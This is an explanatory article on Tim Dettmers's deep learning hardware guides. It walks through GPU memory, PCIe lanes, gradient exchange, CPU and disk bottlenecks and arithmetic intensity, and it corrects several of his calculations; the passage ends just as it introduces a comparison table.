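# Tim Dettmers's hardware guide and his writing on deep learning compute

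## What did Tim Dettmers write about hardware, and what is needed to follow it?

Tim Dettmers is a machine learning researcher who has blogged about deep learning since 2014. Deep learning is the branch of AI that trains neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and it takes a lot of computing. Most of that computing runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), processors that do many simple calculations at once and were first sold for video games. The blog's best-known posts advise people which GPU to buy and what other hardware to use with it. In later writing, Dettmers applies the same hardware reasoning to AI as a whole and concludes that progress is close to a physical limit.

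Dettmers is a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI and an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to *Fellows Community*, the directory of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder that made him a fellow in 2024. He earned his doctorate at the University of Washington. In *Research Interests*, the biography on his site, he says his main goal is to empower everyone to make AI their own. His research, like much of his blog, is largely about memory. He created bitsandbytes, a software library that shrinks neural networks by storing their numbers in fewer bits, and he is the first author of QLoRA, a method for adapting large language models with much less memory than usual.

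Dettmers published his main posts on hardware from 2014 to 2025. The *Parallel Computing Archives* and *Uncategorized Archives* on his site include several of them, with their dates.

- September 2014, *How To Build and Use a Multi GPU System for Deep Learning*: how he put together a small cluster (several computers working on one job) and programmed it.
- October and November 2014, *How to Parallelize Deep Learning on GPUs*, in two parts: two ways to divide the training of one network among several GPUs.
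- 2014 to January 2023, *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning*: the GPU buying guide, with a version history of 17 entries.
- 2015, rewritten in December 2018, *A Full Hardware Guide to Deep Learning*: advice on the whole machine, starting with the mistakes that waste the most money.
- July 2015, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*: a comparison of the computing in a brain with the computing in deep learning.
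- October 2018, *TPUs vs GPUs for Transformers (BERT)*: a comparison of GPUs with Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), a processor for matrix multiplication above all.
- December 2025, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*: an argument that physical limits rule out artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system that can do everything humans can, physical work included.

Dettmers still writes the blog, though he has changed fields. In a January 2026 post, he says he left research on low-precision numbers in August 2024 to work on coding agents, partly because he saw diminishing returns in efficiency research. In September 2026, he argued in *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) that the most exciting work of the next decade will come from university labs because of their limited resources.

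The product names and prices in the buying guides date from when each guide was written. The last revision of the GPU guide covers Nvidia cards only up to the RTX 40 series and the H100, which were new in early 2023. The reasoning behind the recommendations is about how data moves through a machine, and a reader who knows a dozen or so terms can follow it.

### One training step

Training a network means running it on examples, measuring the error in its outputs, and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. Each repetition is called a training step, and a computer may run hundreds of thousands of them.

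In the hardware guide, Dettmers times such a step for ResNet-152, a network that recognises objects in photographs. He uses 32 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. These form a mini-batch, the group of examples that the machine processes in one step. In the first of his 2014 posts on parallel training, Dettmers explains why using the whole collection at every step would be wasteful. With handwritten digits, a mini-batch of about 128 already captures about ten common mistakes per digit, which is enough to push the weights in a good direction. A mini-batch of 512 would also catch subtler errors, but it would take four times the work, and there is little sense in fine-tuning a network that still makes gross errors.

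The pictures start on disk. Each has 225 × 225 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the mini-batch contains 32 × 225 × 225 × 3 numbers, or 4.86 million. At four bytes each, they take up about 19 MB, which a hard drive reading 100 MB per second delivers in roughly 185 milliseconds.

The data goes from the disk into RAM, the computer's main memory. The CPU, the general-purpose processor, uses RAM as it crops or rescales the pictures, packs them into a mini-batch and sends the GPU its commands. The mini-batch then crosses to the GPU card over PCIe lanes, parallel links that connect the GPUs to the CPU and RAM. With 16 lanes, the transfer takes 1.1 milliseconds in theory and about 2 in practice.

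The mini-batch is stored in the card's GPU memory, which also holds the weights. Dettmers sometimes calls this memory "GPU RAM" or "global memory", and readers can easily mistake it for the computer's RAM. They are separate chips, and a machine can have plenty of one and too little of the other.

GPU memory is large, up to 80 GB in the guide's figures, but slow to reach from the units that do the arithmetic. The GPU therefore copies data through a series of smaller, faster stores closer to those units. The L2 cache comes first and serves the whole chip. Dettmers lists 6 MB of it for Nvidia's RTX 30 series and 72 MB for the RTX 40 series. Shared memory comes next, with about 128 KB for each streaming multiprocessor, the GPU's counterpart to a CPU core. An RTX 3090 has around 80 streaming multiprocessors. The registers are closest to the arithmetic units and hold the few numbers in use at that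 moment. A big matrix will not fit into shared memory, let alone registers, so the GPU works through it in tiles, which are blocks small enough for the fast memory.

The arithmetic is mostly matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and a typical layer of a network multiplies a table of inputs by a table of weights. In the second 2014 post on parallel training, Dettmers describes a layer that multiplies 128 examples, each with 1,000 inputs, by a 1000 × 500 weight matrix. The result has 128 × 500 = 64,000 entries. Each entry is a sum of 1,000 products, so the layer requires 64 million multiplications and about as many additions. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, so this small layer requires about 128 million FLOP. Nvidia's newer GPUs contain Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices very quickly.

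This forward pass turns the pictures into guesses, layer by layer. The GPU keeps the intermediate results in memory for the next stage. It then compares the guesses with the correct labels and runs the backward pass, from the last layer to the first, to compute the gradient. The gradient is a measure, for every weight, of how much and in which direction the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, and for ResNet-152 and 32 pictures the two together take 216 milliseconds. Finally, an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into changes, updates the weights before the next step begins.

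Training on several GPUs also requires moving data between them. In data parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples, so four GPUs might take 32 each from a mini-batch of 128. They have to average their gradients before the update. The gradient contains one number per weight, so for a single 1000 × 1000 matrix, each GPU has to send 4 million bytes to every other GPU. Model parallelism divides the weights instead. Four GPUs each hold a 1000 × 250 slice of the matrix, work on the same examples, and exchange their outputs after every layer. In both cases, the data travels over the interconnect, which means the links between processors. These include PCIe inside a machine, network cards between machines, and NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection between GPUs.

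### Four quantities that buyers confuse

A specification sheet lists several different measures of speed and size. The examples in this table come from the 2014 cluster post and the GPU guide, except the Titan RTX, which appears in the hardware guide.

| Quantity | Unit | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | FLOP/s | How quickly the GPU can calculate once it has the numbers | 660 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits (RTX 4090) |
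| Memory capacity | GB | How large a model and mini-batch fit on the card | 24 GB (Titan RTX) |
| Memory bandwidth | GB/s | How quickly numbers travel between GPU memory and the chip | 1,555 GB/s (A100) |
| Interconnect bandwidth | GB/s or Gbit/s | How quickly processors can exchange data | 15.75 GB/s (PCIe 3.0, 16 lanes) |

The two bandwidths share a unit, but one is about a hundred times the other. At the listed rates, an A100 can read 2 GB of weights from its own memory in 1.3 milliseconds, while sending them over PCIe 3.0 takes 127 milliseconds. A network card like the ones Dettmers bought on eBay in 2014 would need 400 milliseconds. Those cards ran at 40 Gbit/s, which is slower than PCIe because network makers count in bits, and dividing by eight gives 5 GB/s.

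More memory capacity does not make a GPU faster, as Dettmers learned when he built a cluster. He owned two GPUs with 6 GB each and wanted to train models too large for one card, so he bought more of the same cards until the cluster had 24 GB in total. In the 2014 post he calls this "a rather foolish (and expensive) idea", because at the time he did not know how such large models would perform or how to judge a GPU's performance.

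### Precision and the size of a model

The example above assumed four bytes for every number, but you can choose the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. A byte is eight bits, so a billion weights take 4 GB at 32 bits, 2 GB at 16, 1 GB at 8 and 0.5 GB at 4. A language model with 70 billion weights takes 280 GB, 140 GB, 70 GB and 35 GB at the same precisions, so its weights need several GPUs at 32 bits but can fit on one large card at 4.

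Training a model takes much more memory than storing its weights. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues put the memory for fine-tuning LLaMA2-70B (training the finished 70-billion-weight model a little further) at 840 GB. They give 84 GB for a model with 7 billion weights and 132 GB for one with 11 billion, so all three figures work out to 12 bytes per weight. A common training setup accounts for this total. Each weight and its gradient take two bytes apiece at 16 bits, and Adam, the most popular optimizer, keeps two running averages per weight at 32 bits, which adds eight bytes. QLoRA avoids most of this by storing the original weights at 4 bits, leaving them fixed, and training a small number of added weights. The 70-billion-weight model then needs 46 GB, of which the original weights take up 35 GB.

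Lower precision also helps with speed. At 8 bits instead of 16, the same memory bandwidth carries twice as many numbers per second and the caches hold twice as many. But rounding is coarser, because 8 bits can distinguish only 256 values and 4 bits only 16, though the designer of a number format can choose which 16. In the GPU guide, Dettmers warns that transformers, the network design behind current language models, can become very unstable at 8 bits and crash during training. His solution is to keep a few dimensions of the data at higher precision and compress the rest.

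In his 2018 hardware guide, Dettmers writes that RTX cards, which can run in 16 bits, can train models twice as big as the older GTX cards with the same memory. This rule of thumb needs some care. When a reader asked whether an RTX laptop with 6 GB would then match a 12 GB GTX card, Dettmers replied that 6 GB was a bit small and recommended the 8 GB model. He gave no reason, but one may be that only the numbers the software actually stores at 16 bits shrink by half. In many image networks of that period, intermediate results filled most of the memory, so the doubling was a fair approximation. For a large language model trained with Adam, moving the weights and gradients from 32 bits to 16 reduces the total memory per weight by only a quarter, from 16 bytes to 12.

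### The part that holds up the rest

The speed of the machine depends on how fast each part runs and on whether the parts work at the same time. In the ResNet-152 example, the disk takes 185 milliseconds to read a mini-batch and the GPU takes 216 to process it. If the software reads the next mini-batch while the GPU works on the current one, a step takes 216 milliseconds, and a faster disk would not shorten it. If the software starts reading only when the GPU has run out of data, a step takes the sum of the two times, about 400 milliseconds.

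Near the top of the hardware guide, Dettmers asks, "Can you identify the hardware part which is at fault for bad performance?" Engineers call this part the bottleneck because it limits the speed of the whole system. Dettmers has identified different bottlenecks in different machines. In 2014, when he had a cluster to build, he blamed the network between computers. By 2023 he was writing about single GPUs whose Tensor Cores sit idle about half the time, even in very large training runs, because they are waiting for data from GPU memory. The 2025 essay applies the same analysis to the future of the whole field.

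## Which parts of a workstation or cluster slow training down?

Dettmers had built seven deep learning workstations, and bought some of the wrong parts for them, by the time he rewrote his hardware guide in December 2018. He ordered the advice by how much money people usually waste on each mistake, starting with the GPU, followed by RAM, the CPU, the disk, the power supply and cooling. Much of his advice is to stop paying extra for fast RAM, powerful CPUs and more PCIe lanes, because the GPU does nearly all the computation.

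GPU memory is one of the few things Dettmers tells people not to skimp on. A slow card only makes training take longer, but a model that doesn't fit on the card can't be trained in the ordinary way. In 2018 he recommended at least 11 GB for research that aims at record scores, 8 GB for most other research and for startups, and 4 to 8 GB for machine learning competitions on Kaggle. *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning* (Dettmers, 2023) recommends more, with at least 12 GB for generating images and 24 GB for work with transformers.

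Dettmers recommends buying the cheapest RAM, and at least as much of it as your largest GPU has memory. Clock rate hardly matters because software can put mini-batches in pinned memory, a region of RAM that the GPU can copy from without involving the CPU. Without pinned memory, he estimates that faster RAM gives a gain of 0–3%. He also says that the amount of RAM does not affect training speed, but that having enough makes programming more comfortable because working around shortages takes concentration.

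Dettmers recommends two CPU cores per GPU if the CPU prepares the data during training, for example by cropping pictures. He estimates that each additional core then improves performance by 0–5%, but says he has "not done hard tests". If the data is prepared beforehand, he recommends one core per GPU.

The power supply should cover the CPU and all GPUs, plus 10% for other parts and about 10% as a safety margin. Four 250-watt GPUs and a 150-watt CPU need a 1,400-watt supply. Dettmers expected a good supply to outlast several generations of GPUs because GPUs would become more efficient. But the RTX 3090 in his later cost calculations draws 350 watts, and four of them would need a supply of about 1,900 watts.

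Cooling can matter more than the choice of parts. At around 80 °C a GPU slows itself down, which reduces performance by up to 10% with one card and 10–25% when several cards heat each other. Dettmers recommends blower fans, which push hot air out of the case, or water cooling. An expensive case makes little difference. In the 2023 guide, he says case design lowers temperatures by 1–3 °C, while a gap between the cards lowers them by 10–30 °C.

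### PCIe lanes with one GPU

Dettmers writes, "People go crazy about PCIe lanes!" He responds with the example of ResNet-152, where the GPU computes for 216 milliseconds on each 19 MB mini-batch. The following times assume that transfer and computation do not overlap.

| PCIe lanes | Transfer in theory | Transfer in practice | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.1 ms | 2 ms | 218 ms |
| 8 | 2.3 ms | 5 ms | 221 ms |
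| 4 | 4.5 ms | 9 ms | 225 ms |

Going from 4 PCIe lanes to 16 makes training about 3% faster (225/218 = 1.032). There is no gain if the next mini-batch is transferred to the GPU while it is still working on the current one.

GPUs have become much faster since 2018. On a GPU ten times as fast, the computation would take 21.6 ms, and using four lanes would slow training by 30% if transfer and computation did not overlap. With overlap, four lanes would still cause no slowdown, because the 9 ms transfer would finish during the computation. Software can also send each colour value as a single byte and let the GPU convert it, which cuts the data transferred to a quarter. In *From JPEG to CUDA Batch*, Iglovikov (2026) timed several image loaders that do this on an Nvidia L4 GPU. The fastest of these delivered a median of 17.1 batches of 256 pictures per second, or about 0.66 GB/s. Four lanes of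 the older PCIe 3.0 can carry nearly 4 GB/s.

### Exchanging gradients between GPUs

The links between GPUs matter when the GPUs have to exchange data at every training step. In the 2014 cluster post, Dettmers calls the network the main bottleneck, because affordable network cards moved about 4 GB/s, compared with 15.75 GB/s for PCIe 3.0. Most network cards also could not read GPU memory, so data sent between GPUs in different machines had to pass through both machines' CPUs and network cards. He recommended using MPI, a standard library for passing messages between processes, and network cards that support GPUDirect RDMA, which bypasses the CPUs.

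Dettmers's post on data parallelism calculates how long GPUs take to exchange gradients over a network. In his example, six GPUs, three in each of two machines, train a layer with a 1000 × 1000 weight matrix, and each sends its 4 MB of gradients to the five others. Each transfer takes 0.75 ms over a 40 Gbit/s network card. Each GPU makes three transfers over the network and shares the card with two other GPUs, so the exchange takes 3 × 3 × 0.75 = 6.75 ms. (He writes 7.75, apparently a slip.) Computing the layer takes only about 0.6 ms. With four machines, the exchange takes 20.25 ms, and he concludes that data parallelism does not scale with the size of the cluster.

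That conclusion depends on every GPU sending its whole gradient to every other GPU. Training software now commonly arranges the GPUs in a ring instead. For example, a network with 60 million weights has a 240 MB gradient at 32 bits. Each of four GPUs divides its gradient into four pieces of 60 MB. In each round, every GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to that piece. After three rounds, each GPU holds the finished sum for one piece, and three more rounds carry the finished pieces to every GPU. Each GPU has then sent six pieces, or 360 MB. In general, N GPUs with a gradient of size S each send 2 × (N − 1)/N × S, which is less than twice the gradient's size however many GPUs there are. For the 2014 cluster, a ring would shorten the exchange from 6.75 ms to about 1.3 ms with two machines, and from 20.25 ms to about 1.4 ms with four.

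The time for 360 MB depends on the link. Gradients at 8 bits instead of 32 reduce it to a quarter.

| Link | Rate | 32-bit gradients | 8-bit gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 3.0, 8 lanes | 8 GB/s | 45 ms | 11 ms |
| 50 Gbit/s network | 6.25 GB/s | 58 ms | 14 ms |
| 10 Gbit/s Ethernet | 1.25 GB/s | 288 ms | 72 ms |
| Gigabit Ethernet | 0.125 GB/s | 2.9 s | 0.72 s |

A 2015 GPU needed about 100 ms to process one mini-batch with AlexNet, a 2012 image network with about 60 million weights. If four GPUs each process a full mini-batch and then exchange gradients over PCIe, they finish all four in 145 ms, 2.8 times as fast as a single GPU. Over gigabit Ethernet, the same work takes 3 seconds, and a single GPU would finish the four mini-batches seven times faster.

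Much of the gradient exchange can also overlap with computation, because the gradients of the last layers are ready while the GPU is still computing those of earlier layers. Dettmers therefore worries little about PCIe lanes in small machines. In 2018 he wrote that he would not care about lanes at all with two or three GPUs, but wanted eight per GPU with four. In the 2023 guide he estimates that using four lanes per GPU would slow a four-GPU machine by 5–10%. He recommends a network bandwidth of at least 50 Gbit/s between machines.

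Many university clusters have slower networks than that. BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, has about 340 million weights, so its gradient is 680 MB at 16 bits and each machine in a large ring sends nearly 1.4 GB. On 10 Gbit/s Ethernet this takes 1.1 seconds. If a machine computes a mini-batch in 0.25 seconds and then waits for the exchange to finish before starting the next, it spends less than a fifth of its time computing. Adding up the gradients of 16 mini-batches before each exchange raises that to almost four fifths, but it also makes the effective mini-batch 16 times larger, so the model improves less per example.

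Dividing a mini-batch among many GPUs also makes each GPU less efficient, which no network can fix. A mini-batch of 128 spread over eight GPUs leaves 16 examples for each, too few to fill the 64 × 128 tiles that Nvidia's matrix library used in 2014. Dettmers warns that with fewer than 64 examples per GPU, much of the fast memory is wasted. He cites the researcher Alex Krizhevsky, who measured speedups of 3.74 times on four GPUs and 6.25 times on eight.

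### Sending fewer bits

In *8-Bit Approximations for Parallelism in Deep Learning* (2015), Dettmers tried to reduce network traffic by compressing the data that GPUs send. He presented the paper at ICLR in 2016, and he cites it in the hardware guide for his claim that PCIe lanes are "really important" with 96 GPUs.

Ordinary 8-bit rounding handles gradients badly because they range from large to tiny. In Dettmers's 8-bit format, the first bit is the sign. The number of zeros that follow gives the power of ten, a 1 marks the end of the zeros, and the remaining bits pick a value by repeatedly halving an interval. Large numbers need fewer zeros, which leaves more bits for accuracy. For example, 0.2345678 becomes 0.236719, while 0.0000234 becomes 0.000019. Each GPU compresses its numbers before sending them, and the receiving GPU expands them back to 32 bits for the arithmetic.

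Using 8-bit instead of 32-bit communication during training had little effect on accuracy. AlexNet's top-5 error on ImageNet (the share of pictures for which the right label was not among its five best guesses) was 18.65% with 8 bits and 18.55% with 32. Dettmers found no meaningful difference on two smaller image collections either.

The speedups are weaker evidence. Dettmers timed transfers between two GTX Titan cards and found that sending 8-bit instead of 32-bit values halved the total time, including compression, although the messages were a quarter of the size. He then used these timings in a model of training, which predicted that four GPUs would give a speedup of 3.53 times at 32 bits and 3.67 times at 8 bits, so compression gains about 4%. The gain is small because the GPUs already transfer the convolutional layers' gradients while computing, and those layers account for most of AlexNet's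 computation.

For 96 GPUs in 32 machines, the model predicts speedups of up to 23 times with 32-bit messages and 50 times with 8-bit ones. Dettmers did not run such a cluster. He checked the model against Krizhevsky's four-GPU system, which it matched to within about 1%. The cluster estimate also appears to contain an error. The appendix lists the 8-bit messages at an eighth of the size of the 32-bit ones (13.5 kB against 108, for example), when they should be a quarter. The figure of 50 is therefore probably too high, though 8-bit messages would surely still give a larger speedup than 32-bit ones.

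### Can the CPU and disk keep up?

Dettmers's figures for CPU cores were untested, but two cores per GPU was more than enough for his own example. In that example, a GPU training ResNet-152 processes 32 images every 216 ms, or 148 per second. In Iglovikov's benchmark, 15 CPU workers running the fastest CPU-based loader prepared about 4,400 images per second, or about 290 each, so one worker could supply about two such GPUs.

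The rule fails when the GPU is faster or the network is lighter. Mohan, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Data Stalls in DNN Training*, measured how long GPUs in a Microsoft cluster waited for data. They ran each job with artificial data already on the GPU, then with real data held in RAM, and finally with data read from disk. The slowdown from the first run to the second is due to preparing the data, and the further slowdown in the third is due to reading it. On V100 GPUs, ResNet-50 needed three or four cores per GPU, but the lighter ResNet-18 and AlexNet needed 12 to 24. With three cores per GPU, ResNet-18 spent half its time waiting, even when the GPU did part of the preparation. On the GTX 1080 Ti, one of the cards in Dettmers's guide, three CPU threads were enough when the GPU did the same share of the preparation. His rule suited the cards he was recommending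 but was already too low for the data-centre cards of the time.

The gap has widened since. In a worked example from *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents software for modelling machine learning hardware, eight A100 GPUs train ResNet-50 at 58,000 pictures per second. At the assumed 850 pictures per second per worker, even 64 workers fall slightly short, and Dettmers's four threads per GPU would supply less than half of what the GPUs can use. This calculation may well be optimistic, since Iglovikov's workers managed only about a third of the assumed rate.

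But more cores do not always help. In *MinatoLoader*, Nouaji, Bitchebe and colleagues (2025) tested servers with 10 to 32 CPU cores per GPU and still found that PyTorch's standard data loader kept the GPUs only 46% busy on average. The GPUs sat idle because the loader held back each mini-batch until its slowest example was ready, and preparing one 3D medical scan took anywhere from 0.01 to 2.2 seconds. Their loader sets slow examples aside and fills the mini-batch with others, which raised the average to 90%. Part of that gain comes from a speech test with artificial delays of 3 or 10 seconds on every fifth example, so the gain should be smaller on typical jobs.

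Dettmers's advice on disks depends on loading the next mini-batch while the GPU processes the current one. His estimate of 185 ms to read a mini-batch is roughly right, but he gets it by assuming that the disk reads 19 MB of decoded numbers at 100 MB/s. ImageNet's compressed pictures average about 114 kB, so 32 of them take up only 3.7 MB. They are scattered across the disk, however, and the hard drives that Mohan and colleagues tested read such files at only 15–50 MB/s. Reading a mini-batch would therefore take 73 to 243 ms, most of which could overlap with computation on a single GPU of 2018. Eight such GPUs would need about 135 MB/s, which is too much for a hard drive but well within the 530 MB/s of the SSD in the same study.

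The same measurements contradict his claim that the amount of RAM does not affect training speed. An operating system keeps recently read files in spare RAM, so a machine with more RAM reads less from disk. When only 35% of the data fitted in RAM, 10–70% of each network's training time on the SSD server was spent waiting for storage. For AlexNet, Mohan and colleagues estimated that enough RAM to hold half the data would remove this wait. More RAM than that would not have helped, because the CPU was then the bottleneck.

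Finding the slow part may take several attempts. *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) describes GPUs that were busy only 10–15% of the time. Keeping part of the data in RAM raised this to over 60%, which suggested that the network storage was slowing training. But copying the data to a local disk did not help, because the CPU was still converting every batch to another format just before use.

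Text puts much less load on the machine. Mohan and colleagues found no waiting for data with BERT-Large or GNMT, a translation model, because software prepares the text once before training and reuses it. Someone who trains only language models can still follow Dettmers's advice to buy a modest CPU.

### Models too large for one card

The 2018 advice assumes that the model fits on one GPU. Several of its rules fail for the many people who now work with language models that do not fit. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take 14 GB at 16 bits each, too much for an 8 GB card. The card can run the model at 4 bits per weight, but ordinary fine-tuning needs 84 GB.

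One solution is to divide each layer among several GPUs, which can reduce the traffic between them, as Dettmers (2014) explains in *model parallelism deep learning*. With two GPUs, a 1000 × 500 weight matrix and a mini-batch of 128 examples, data parallelism sends 500,000 gradient values. Model parallelism sends as few as 128,000 values, because the GPUs exchange the layer's outputs and errors instead. But this number grows with the mini-batch, and the advantage disappears at 500 examples. The GPUs also cannot overlap the exchange with other work, since the next layer needs the complete result.

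For a large language model, this traffic is heavy. LLaMA2-70B has 80 layers and represents each token, a word or part of one, by 8,192 numbers. When four GPUs share every layer, they add up their partial results twice per layer. For 4,096 tokens at 16 bits, each sum covers 67 MB, and if the GPUs pass the data around a ring, each sends about 16 GB during one forward pass. That takes 1 second over 16 lanes of PCIe 3.0 and 4 seconds over four lanes. The arithmetic takes about 1 second if each GPU sustains 150 trillion FLOP/s. Going from 4 lanes to 16 would make the pass about 2.5 times as fast, whereas Dettmers found a 3% gain for ResNet-152.

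The same estimate is hard to reconcile with his claim in the 2023 guide that NVLink yields almost no benefit below 128 GPUs. The A100's NVLink, at 300 GB/s in each direction, would cut the exchange to about 0.05 seconds. His claim holds for data parallelism with small models. Owners of PCIe machines can avoid most of the traffic by giving each GPU 20 whole layers, which leaves only three transfers of 67 MB. The GPUs then have to work on different parts of the batch at the same time, or three of the four will be idle at any moment.

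Another solution is offloading, or keeping part of the model in RAM. At 4 bits, LLaMA2-70B takes 35 GB, so a 24 GB card leaves at least 11 GB in RAM. Copying that to the GPU for each token takes 0.7 seconds over 16 lanes and 2.8 seconds over four. If the CPU computes those layers instead, RAM speed limits how fast the model generates tokens, and the clock rate that Dettmers dismissed as marketing makes a real difference. Ordinary desktop memory reads 11 GB in about 0.14 seconds at 4,800 million transfers per second and 0.11 seconds at 6,000 million.

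Offloading also breaks the rule that RAM need only match the largest GPU's memory. To fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on a 24 GB card, one could leave the 14 GB of weights on the card and move the gradients and Adam's running averages to RAM. Those take 70 GB, nearly three times the 24 GB of RAM that would satisfy the rule. Dettmers's advice to start small and buy more RAM when needed relied on RAM being cheap. With memory in short supply in 2026, a buyer who expects to offload models or train on large image collections has good reason to buy enough at the start.

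## Why does he rank memory above arithmetic?

A GPU often has to wait for data even when the whole model fits on the card. In the GPU guide, Dettmers ranks Tensor Cores as the most important factor in a card's speed, followed by memory bandwidth, the caches and, last, FLOP/s. Tensor Cores do arithmetic, but he recommends no card without them. Among cards that have them, he considers memory bandwidth one of the best single indicators of speed.

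### A small multiplication, cycle by cycle

Dettmers explains the ranking with the example of multiplying two 32 × 32 matrices. He measures time in cycles, or ticks of the processor's clock. On GPUs of Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100 and the RTX 30 series, he says a read takes about 380 cycles from GPU memory, 200 from the L2 cache and 34 from shared memory. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a sum takes 4 cycles, and a Tensor Core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices in one cycle.

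Without Tensor Cores, the GPU loads both matrices into shared memory (200 cycles), reads from there eight times (8 × 34) and does eight rounds of arithmetic (8 × 4), for a total of 504 cycles. With Tensor Cores, it needs only one read from shared memory and one round of arithmetic, so the total is 200 + 34 + 1 = 235 cycles. Newer GPUs can also fetch the next tile while they work on the current one, which shortens the wait for each load by 35 cycles and brings the total per tile to 165 + 34 + 1 = 200 cycles.

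These sums use 200 cycles for GPU memory, although his own list gives 380. The 200 belongs to the L2 cache.

| Method | Total with 200 cycles | Total with 380 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Without Tensor Cores | 504 | 684 |
| With Tensor Cores | 235 | 415 |
| With Tensor Cores and overlapped loading | 200 | 380 |

The correction helps his argument. With Tensor Cores, the load from GPU memory now takes 92% of the time instead of 85%, and Tensor Cores speed up the multiplication by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.1. The true latency may lie between the original and corrected values, since *Demystifying the Nvidia Ampere Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Instruction-level Analysis* (2022) reports a measurement of about 290 cycles for GPU memory.

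Dettmers also undercounts the arithmetic. The result has 64 blocks of 4 × 4 numbers, and each block is a sum of eight products, so the GPU needs 512 Tensor Core operations where he counts 64. The 64 Tensor Cores in his example would take eight cycles, which is still much less time than loading the data takes.

A bigger problem is that the example is about latency, the time until requested data arrives, but the guide then recommends bandwidth. A GPU can hide latency by working on other data while it waits. Large multiplications provide plenty of other data, so we can't conclude much about them from the example.

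### Does bandwidth predict speed?

In the guide, Dettmers estimates the relative speed of two GPUs with Tensor Cores by dividing their memory bandwidths. The A100 has 1,555 GB/s and the older V100 has 900, so the A100 should be 1.73 times as fast. He checked this against Nvidia's benchmarks, after correcting them for differences in batch size and in the links between GPUs. A translation transformer ran 1.70 times as fast on the A100, and two image networks ran 1.43 and 1.47 times as fast.

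The match for the transformer is impressive, especially since the ratio of arithmetic speeds would have predicted a speedup of 2.5. But other measurements fit the rule less well. *A100 vs V100 Deep Learning Benchmarks*, by Lambda, which sells GPU servers, reports speedups of 1.6 for image networks and 2.6 for language models, with most of the arithmetic at 16 bits. The A100's larger memory may have allowed bigger mini-batches, but Dettmers found that doubling the mini-batch increases speed by only about 13.5%. His rule therefore seems to underestimate newer cards for at least some language models.

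### Arithmetic intensity

Whether memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck depends on the calculation's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs per byte moved to or from GPU memory. The A100 can do 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and move 1.555 trillion bytes per second, so it can do about 200 FLOP in the time it takes to move one byte. If a calculation's intensity is lower than that, memory is the bottleneck and the arithmetic units are idle some of the time.

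Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP. At 16 bits, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the intensity is n/3 FLOP per byte. For n = 4,096 the intensity is 1,365, and the A100 needs at least 0.44 milliseconds for the arithmetic but only 0.06 milliseconds for the data. For n = 32, the size in Dettmers's example, the intensity is 11, so moving the data is bound to take longer than the arithmetic.

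Memory bandwidth limits speed far more when a language model generates text for a single user. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read every weight and use it for one multiplication and one addition. At 16 bits per weight, that is 2 FLOP per 2 bytes, an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte. With 7 billion weights, the A100 takes 9 milliseconds to read 14 GB but could do the arithmetic in 0.045 milliseconds. It can generate at most 111 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

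A company with many users can read each weight once and use it for everyone in a batch. The intensity then equals the number of users in the batch, and at about 200 users the A100 spends as long on arithmetic as on reading memory. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, puts this balance point at around 300 for most GPUs. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, which raises the balance point. For a model that uses an eighth of its weights, it is about 2,400 users.

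The GPU also stores intermediate results (the KV cache) for each user's text so far and has to read them again for every new token. Batching doesn't reduce these reads because users don't share a cache, so with long texts memory can become the bottleneck again at any batch size.

Training processes thousands of tokens at once, so its matrices are large. Even so, Dettmers blames memory for the idle Tensor Cores in GPT-3-sized training runs, where they reach only 45–65% of their top speed. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2018) reports that large matrix multiplications alone reach 90% of the theoretical maximum on a V100. Much of the lost time therefore probably comes from other steps, such as applying a simple function to every number in a matrix, and from waiting for other GPUs. He is partly right about memory, because the simple functions do very little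 arithmetic for each byte they move.

### Tiles and the TPU comparison

A GPU may also have to load the same numbers several times, because its fast memories are small. Larger tiles reduce the reloading, because each number in a 128 × 128 tile is used in 128 multiplications before the chip discards it. According to the GPU guide, reaching a tile in the L2 cache is 3–5 times faster than reaching one in GPU memory, and reaching one in shared memory is 7–10 times faster.

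In October 2018, Dettmers used this reasoning to compare a V100 with Google's TPU for training BERT. He assumed that loads overlap perfectly, so only bandwidth matters. He then calculated how long each chip needs to load the data for a typical step, which multiplies a 256 × 1024 matrix by a 1024 × 1024 matrix.

The TPU works with tiles of 128 × 128, so A has 16 tiles and B has 64. Dettmers pairs every tile of A with every tile of B, which gives 1,024 loads, or 32 MB at 16 bits. These loads take 52 microseconds at 600 GB/s. The V100 has room for tiles of 96 × 96, so A has 33 and B has 121. That gives 3,993 loads, or 70 MB, which take 76 microseconds at 900 GB/s. Dettmers concludes that the GPU is 32% slower, but it actually takes 46% longer, since 32% is how much less time the TPU takes.

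The number of loads is wrong, however. Matrix multiplication combines each column of A with the matching row of B, so a tile of A needs only the tiles in one row of B, of which there are 8 on the TPU and 11 on the GPU. When a reader called Enrique raised this in the comments, Dettmers replied that a TPU can hold only one tile of each matrix at a time and has to reload the tiles of B to add up the results in one place. That would explain some extra loads, but not 1,024. The whole multiplication takes 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 tile products, so even a TPU that kept nothing between products would load only 128 tiles of B.

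The table compares Dettmers's method with a recount that is not in his post. He gives only ratios for 32 and 8 bits, so the times in those rows are calculated using his method.

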